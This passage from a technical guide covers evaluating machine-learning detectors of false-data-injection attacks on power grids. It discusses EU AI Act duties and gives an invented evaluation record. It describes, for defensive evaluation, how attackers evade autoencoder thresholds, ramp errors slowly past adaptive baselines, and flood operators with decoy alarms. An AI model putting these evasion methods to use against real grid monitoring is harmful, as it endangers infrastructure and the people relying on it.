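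Each sequence lasted only 40 steps, so the 0.48 is not the chance of catching a slow attack before it does harm. If a step took five minutes, an attacker adding 0.02 degrees per step would need almost 17 hours to plant an error of 4 degrees. The distance test would probably catch more attacks as the error grew. On the 14-bus grid, where the slowest attack had planted about 0.46 degrees by the end, the test caught all 50. But if the operator kept relearning the normal patterns from recent data, a 17-hour ramp could become part of them, as the long attack on SWaT did. An evaluator should extend slow-ramp tests until the planted error becomes harmful, and keep any automatic updates switched on during the tests.

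### Attacks aimed at an autoencoder's threshold

When a detector's score comes from an autoencoder, a white-box attacker can use the threshold to determine exactly how well the network must reconstruct the false data. *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (Khaw, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a detector for protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when its current is too high. The detector had caught simple false readings with 100% precision and recall. The researchers then searched for readings that would still trip the relay but keep the reconstruction error below the threshold. Their attack evaded the detector with a 100% success rate.

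The attack's search failed when the researchers started from normal readings scaled up to a high current, but succeeded when they started from a fault simulated on a different, smaller power system. An evaluator who tried only the scaled-up readings would have concluded that the detector was robust.

Khaw and colleagues give no results for other thresholds, so it is unclear how much a stricter one would help. An evaluator could find out by repeating the attack at several thresholds and plotting the success rate against false alarms per week. The attack also requires the network's parameters, which an employee or contractor might have. Khaw and colleagues recommend keeping them confidential. Doing so adds no false alarms, but secrecy alone is not a reliable defence for this or other models.

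### Choosing the threshold as a game

Defenders can use game theory to choose a threshold when the attacker will respond to it. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes a trade-off in which a lower threshold forces attackers to weaken their attacks but makes the defender spend more time on false alarms. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) applies game theory to plants where the possible damage varies over time, and balances detection delay against false alarms. For a grid, this could mean a lower threshold during the evening peak, when a line failure would do more harm, and a higher one at night.

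Randomising the threshold can also help. Suppose one attack occurs each year, on a single day, and the attacker knows the policy but not which threshold applies that day. A large attack does $1 million of damage and evades only the high threshold, while a small one does $200,000 of damage and evades both. A flagged attack does no damage. Using the low threshold all year adds $150,000 in investigation costs.

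| Policy | Attacker's best choice | Expected damage | Extra investigations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | large attack | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Always low | small attack | $200,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Low on a random 80% of days | either | $200,000 | $120,000 | $320,000 |

The random policy limits the damage as much as the low threshold does, with a fifth fewer extra investigations. It limits the damage because a large attack now succeeds on only one day in five, which makes it no more attractive than a small one. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* gives a related reason for being unpredictable. If a system sends all its investigators to high-value targets, attackers can attack moderate-value ones without fearing detection.

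Randomising has only a small advantage in this example, and that advantage depends on the assumptions. If the attacker can see the current threshold, or can test it with harmless changes, they will wait for a day when it is high. If attacks come only once in ten years, the high threshold is better, with an expected yearly cost of $100,000 compared with $140,000 for the random policy. An evaluator who recommends a game-theoretic threshold should report how the choice changes with the attack rate and with what the attacker can observe.

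### Attackers who cause false alarms

An attacker can also exploit the threshold by deliberately crossing it, setting off so many alarms that operators miss the one that matters. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack. In its example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins do no damage themselves but keep the operators busy.

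The usual detection measures do not show this failure, because the detector may flag the real attack correctly. Suppose operators can investigate six alarms an hour, and an attacker triggers 59 false alarms in the same hour that a real attack triggers one. If the operators pick alarms at random, they have a 10% chance of reaching the real one within the hour. If the detector's recall is 0.95, they would investigate 9.5% of real attacks within the hour. The evaluator should measure this share at several rates of decoy alarms and compare it with the share on a quiet day.

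Huang and Zhu propose making some alarms less noticeable according to their category, such as their source or how critical they are. The system uses reinforcement learning to choose which ones, based on how the operator handled earlier alarms. In simulations, this reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20% compared with the default strategy. The simulations use a mathematical model of operators' attention and stress, so the result still needs to be tested with real control-room staff. This defence reduces the workload from false alarms, but a real attack may belong to a category that the system has made less noticeable, so an evaluator should include real attacks in every category.

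Raising the threshold during a flood of alarms is a poor defence. The attacker wants the decoys to be detected and can make them as conspicuous as necessary, while the real attack may score only slightly above the old threshold. A threshold that updates automatically could rise in this way without anyone deciding to raise it. If it is set at the 99th percentile of scores in a 12-hour window, just over seven minutes of conspicuous decoys are enough to raise it to the level of their scores.

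Leaving flagged readings out of the window would prevent this, but it would also stop the threshold from adapting to real drift. In the SWaT recording, such a rule would have discarded about 80% of the normal readings for four of the five detectors, and the false alarms would have continued. Operators could decide which flagged readings to leave out, but they would have little time to do so during a flood. The evaluator should therefore test the update rule against a flood of decoys and against a genuine change in the plant, and report the false alarms and missed attacks in each case.

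## What laws and standards require, and what to record

The EU AI Act, the main American guidance and the relevant ISO/IEC standards set no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate for an attack detector, leaving suppliers and operators to choose them. The EU Act is the most demanding because it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to choose metrics, test against thresholds set in advance and document the results. Whether these duties apply to a detector depends mainly on its intended use.

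### Which detectors the EU AI Act covers

The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A grid detector falls under this entry only if it is intended as a safety component.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the EU's definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Recital 55 of the original AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". But a recital only guides the reading of the articles and cannot override them, so a security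 tool whose failure would endanger people might still qualify.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples, which rest on draft guidelines:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, for example to improve later operation | no |
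| Monitors grid communication networks for intrusions, separately from the systems that control the grid | no |
| Warns the control centre of likely outages, as one of several precautions | no |
| Forecasts energy demand | no |
| Serves as a pressure sensor in a water-supply monitoring system | yes |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart. An FDI detector that alerts only a security team resembles the third row. One that warns operators not to trust a line-flow reading is closer to the first, because they may redirect power in response. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, lists six safety functions, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm. A hidden overload could be such a situation. A supplier whose detector can influence switching, dispatch or shutdown should probably prepare for the high-risk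 duties.

The Commission excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, false forecasts led to load shedding, although real operators have more ways to prevent it. An evaluator should therefore not treat the legal category as a measure of possible harm.

If a utility makes a security tool high-risk by connecting it to automatic switching, the utility takes over the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out such a use. A supplier who believes that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk can claim an exemption, but has to document the reasons before selling the system.

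### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The supplier's instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't specify which metrics to use or what values they must reach, but under it the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

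Article 9 requires suppliers to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A supplier who picks the threshold with the best F1 score on the test data would find it hard to show that they set it before testing.

Article 15 also treats faults and attacks separately. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup systems as one remedy. It also requires suppliers of systems that keep learning in service to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The fifth paragraph covers attacks, and names data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A test with random sensor noise is therefore evidence for meeting the fourth paragraph, but little evidence for meeting the fifth.

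A checklist can obscure this distinction. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the supplier has documented error rates and whether it has completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A supplier that tested only with noise could truthfully answer yes to the second. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

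A legal minimum score would stop suppliers from choosing whichever measure makes their product look best, but a detector could meet a single minimum and still miss many attacks. A supplier could reach 95% recall, for instance, by testing mostly on crude attacks, and a detector that never raises an alarm would reach 99% accuracy if attacks made up 1% or less of the test data. A rule requiring suppliers to report recall for each attack type, along with the number of false alarms, would be harder to exploit. Lawmakers could also write it without knowing how many missed attacks or false alarms each plant can tolerate.

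Suppliers can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that Act counts as compliant with the cybersecurity part, but the supplier still has to show accuracy and robustness.

### When the duties apply

The duties for systems on the Annex III list apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

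If a type and model of detector is on the EU market before the new date, its supplier can keep selling it without meeting the duties until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. Adjusting a threshold probably doesn't count, but replacing the machine-learning model might, so the supplier should keep a dated list of both kinds of change.

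### Guidance and technical standards

Outside the EU Act, most of the relevant documents are voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) jointly with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, has published a white paper on machine learning in real-time grid operations. One of its binding standards, CIP-015-1, covers how utilities monitor their internal networks. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks.

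| Document | Does it bind? | What it names | What it leaves to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | no | attacks by stage, goal, access and knowledge | strength of the attacks, acceptable loss |
| CISA and partners | no | false positives, false negatives, base rate | acceptable rates, choice of attacks |
| NERC white paper | no | general considerations, no required score | measures and limits |
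| NERC CIP-015-1 | yes, for the utilities and networks it covers | detection and assessment of unusual network activity | method, recall, false-alarm rate |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | only if a contract or law requires it | confusion matrix, precision, recall, F1, ROC curve and others | which measures to use, minimum scores |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | only if a contract or law requires it | statistical, empirical and formal tests | range of inputs, acceptable change in output |

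CISA and its partners come closest to addressing the base-rate problem, advising operators to understand how false positives "compare to the base rate of true positives". In practice, this means comparing the expected number of false alarms with the expected number of detected attacks. The guidance also recommends testing on separate equipment before live operation, running red-team exercises, logging inputs and outputs, and setting limits at which the operator returns to a system without AI.

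The guidance includes an invented example of a maintenance tool for a generator, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example also requires false alarms to be rare, to come with enough context to act on, and not to tire operators. It sets no numerical limit, so an operator who copied it would have no fixed way to decide whether the tool had raised too many false alarms.

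CISA and its partners advise operators to keep updating models with new plant data, partly to reduce false positives and false negatives. On SWaT, however, such updates sharply cut the recall of some detectors because they treated data from a long attack as normal. CISA and its partners also recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, and an evaluator should include a long attack in that test.

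The ISO/IEC documents are most useful for planning the test. TS 4213 covers leakage between training and test data, and differences that come from the collection method rather than from what the data describe. Part 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods, for example to prove that a neural network's output stays the same over a chosen range of inputs. The evaluator still has to choose a range that matches what an intruder could do.

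Following these documents does not by itself establish compliance with the EU Act. Only harmonised European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal give a supplier a presumption of compliance. CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than industrial equipment.

### An evaluation record for an FDI detector

The detector, regional grid and numbers in the record below are all invented. The state estimator runs every five minutes. The evaluator inserted 50 simulated attacks of each type into copies of the test recording and counted false alarms on the unaltered recording. Recall is the share of attacks that raised an alarm before the deadline, and the median delay includes missed attacks.

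| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | warns control-room staff of falsified measurements; takes no automatic action |
| Harm considered | an overload on one of 12 major lines that the false readings hide from operators |
| Deadline | alarm within 30 minutes of the overload becoming hidden |
| Data split | training 1 January–31 December 2025; threshold 8 January–29 April 2026; testing 7 May–2 September 2026; one-week gaps between them |
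| Base rate assumed | one two-hour attack a year, or 0.023% of runs; also checked at one in ten years and ten a year |
| Minimum recall, fixed beforehand | lower end of the 95% interval at least 0.60 for every attack type |
| Crude value change | recall 0.98 (0.90–1.00); median delay 5 minutes |
| Replay of old measurements | recall 0.92 (0.81–0.97); median delay 10 minutes |
| Stealthy injection | recall 0.82 (0.69–0.90); median delay 15 minutes |
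| Slow stealthy ramp | recall 0.38 (0.26–0.52); median delay over 30 minutes; **fails** |
| Stealthy injection adapted to the detector | recall 0.24 (0.14–0.37); median delay over 30 minutes; **fails** |
| Limits on the attacks | meters at no more than four substations; stealthy attacks follow the nonlinear grid equations, pass the bad-data test and still hide the overload; the adapted attacker knows the model and threshold and has ten restarts |
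| Attacks not tried | poisoned training data, floods of decoy alarms, control of more than four substations |
| False-alarm budget | one separate alarm a week, agreed with the control room; flags less than 30 minutes apart count as one alarm |
| Threshold and its grounds | score of 14.2, the lowest that gave no more than eight alarms in the 16 weeks of threshold data, or half the budget |
| Achieved false-alarm rate | seven alarms in 17 weeks, or 0.41 a week; 95% upper limit 0.77; **passes** |
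| Expected share of alarms that are real | 4% at one stealthy injection a year; 0.4% at one in ten years; 28% at ten a year |
| Fallback | the ordinary bad-data test keeps running; staff switch the detector off after ten false alarms in a day |
| Recalibration | by 1 March 2027; sooner after a change to the meters, grid layout or software, or after more than three false alarms in a week; no automatic updates |
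| Decision | use as an additional warning; do not rely on it against slow ramps or an informed attacker |
| Attachments | confusion matrix for each attack type, test code, software versions, dated signatures |

The detector meets its false-alarm budget but fails two of its five recall requirements. Pooling all 250 attacks would have hidden these failures, because the overall recall is 0.67 with an interval from 0.61 to 0.72, which is just above the minimum. The evaluator should keep the failed rows in the record so the operator can see where the grid needs other protection, such as independent meters on the 12 lines.

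The false-alarm result comes from a test that ran from May to early September, so it provides no evidence about winter. Counting alarms during the first winter would show whether the threshold has to change before March.

If the detector counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the supplier would have to state its accuracy, the metrics used and its known limits in the instructions for use. The supplier could publish the recall and false-alarm figures but withhold the threshold, because knowing it would help an attacker stay just below it. The full record, including the threshold, belongs in the technical documentation, where the Act already requires signed and dated test reports.
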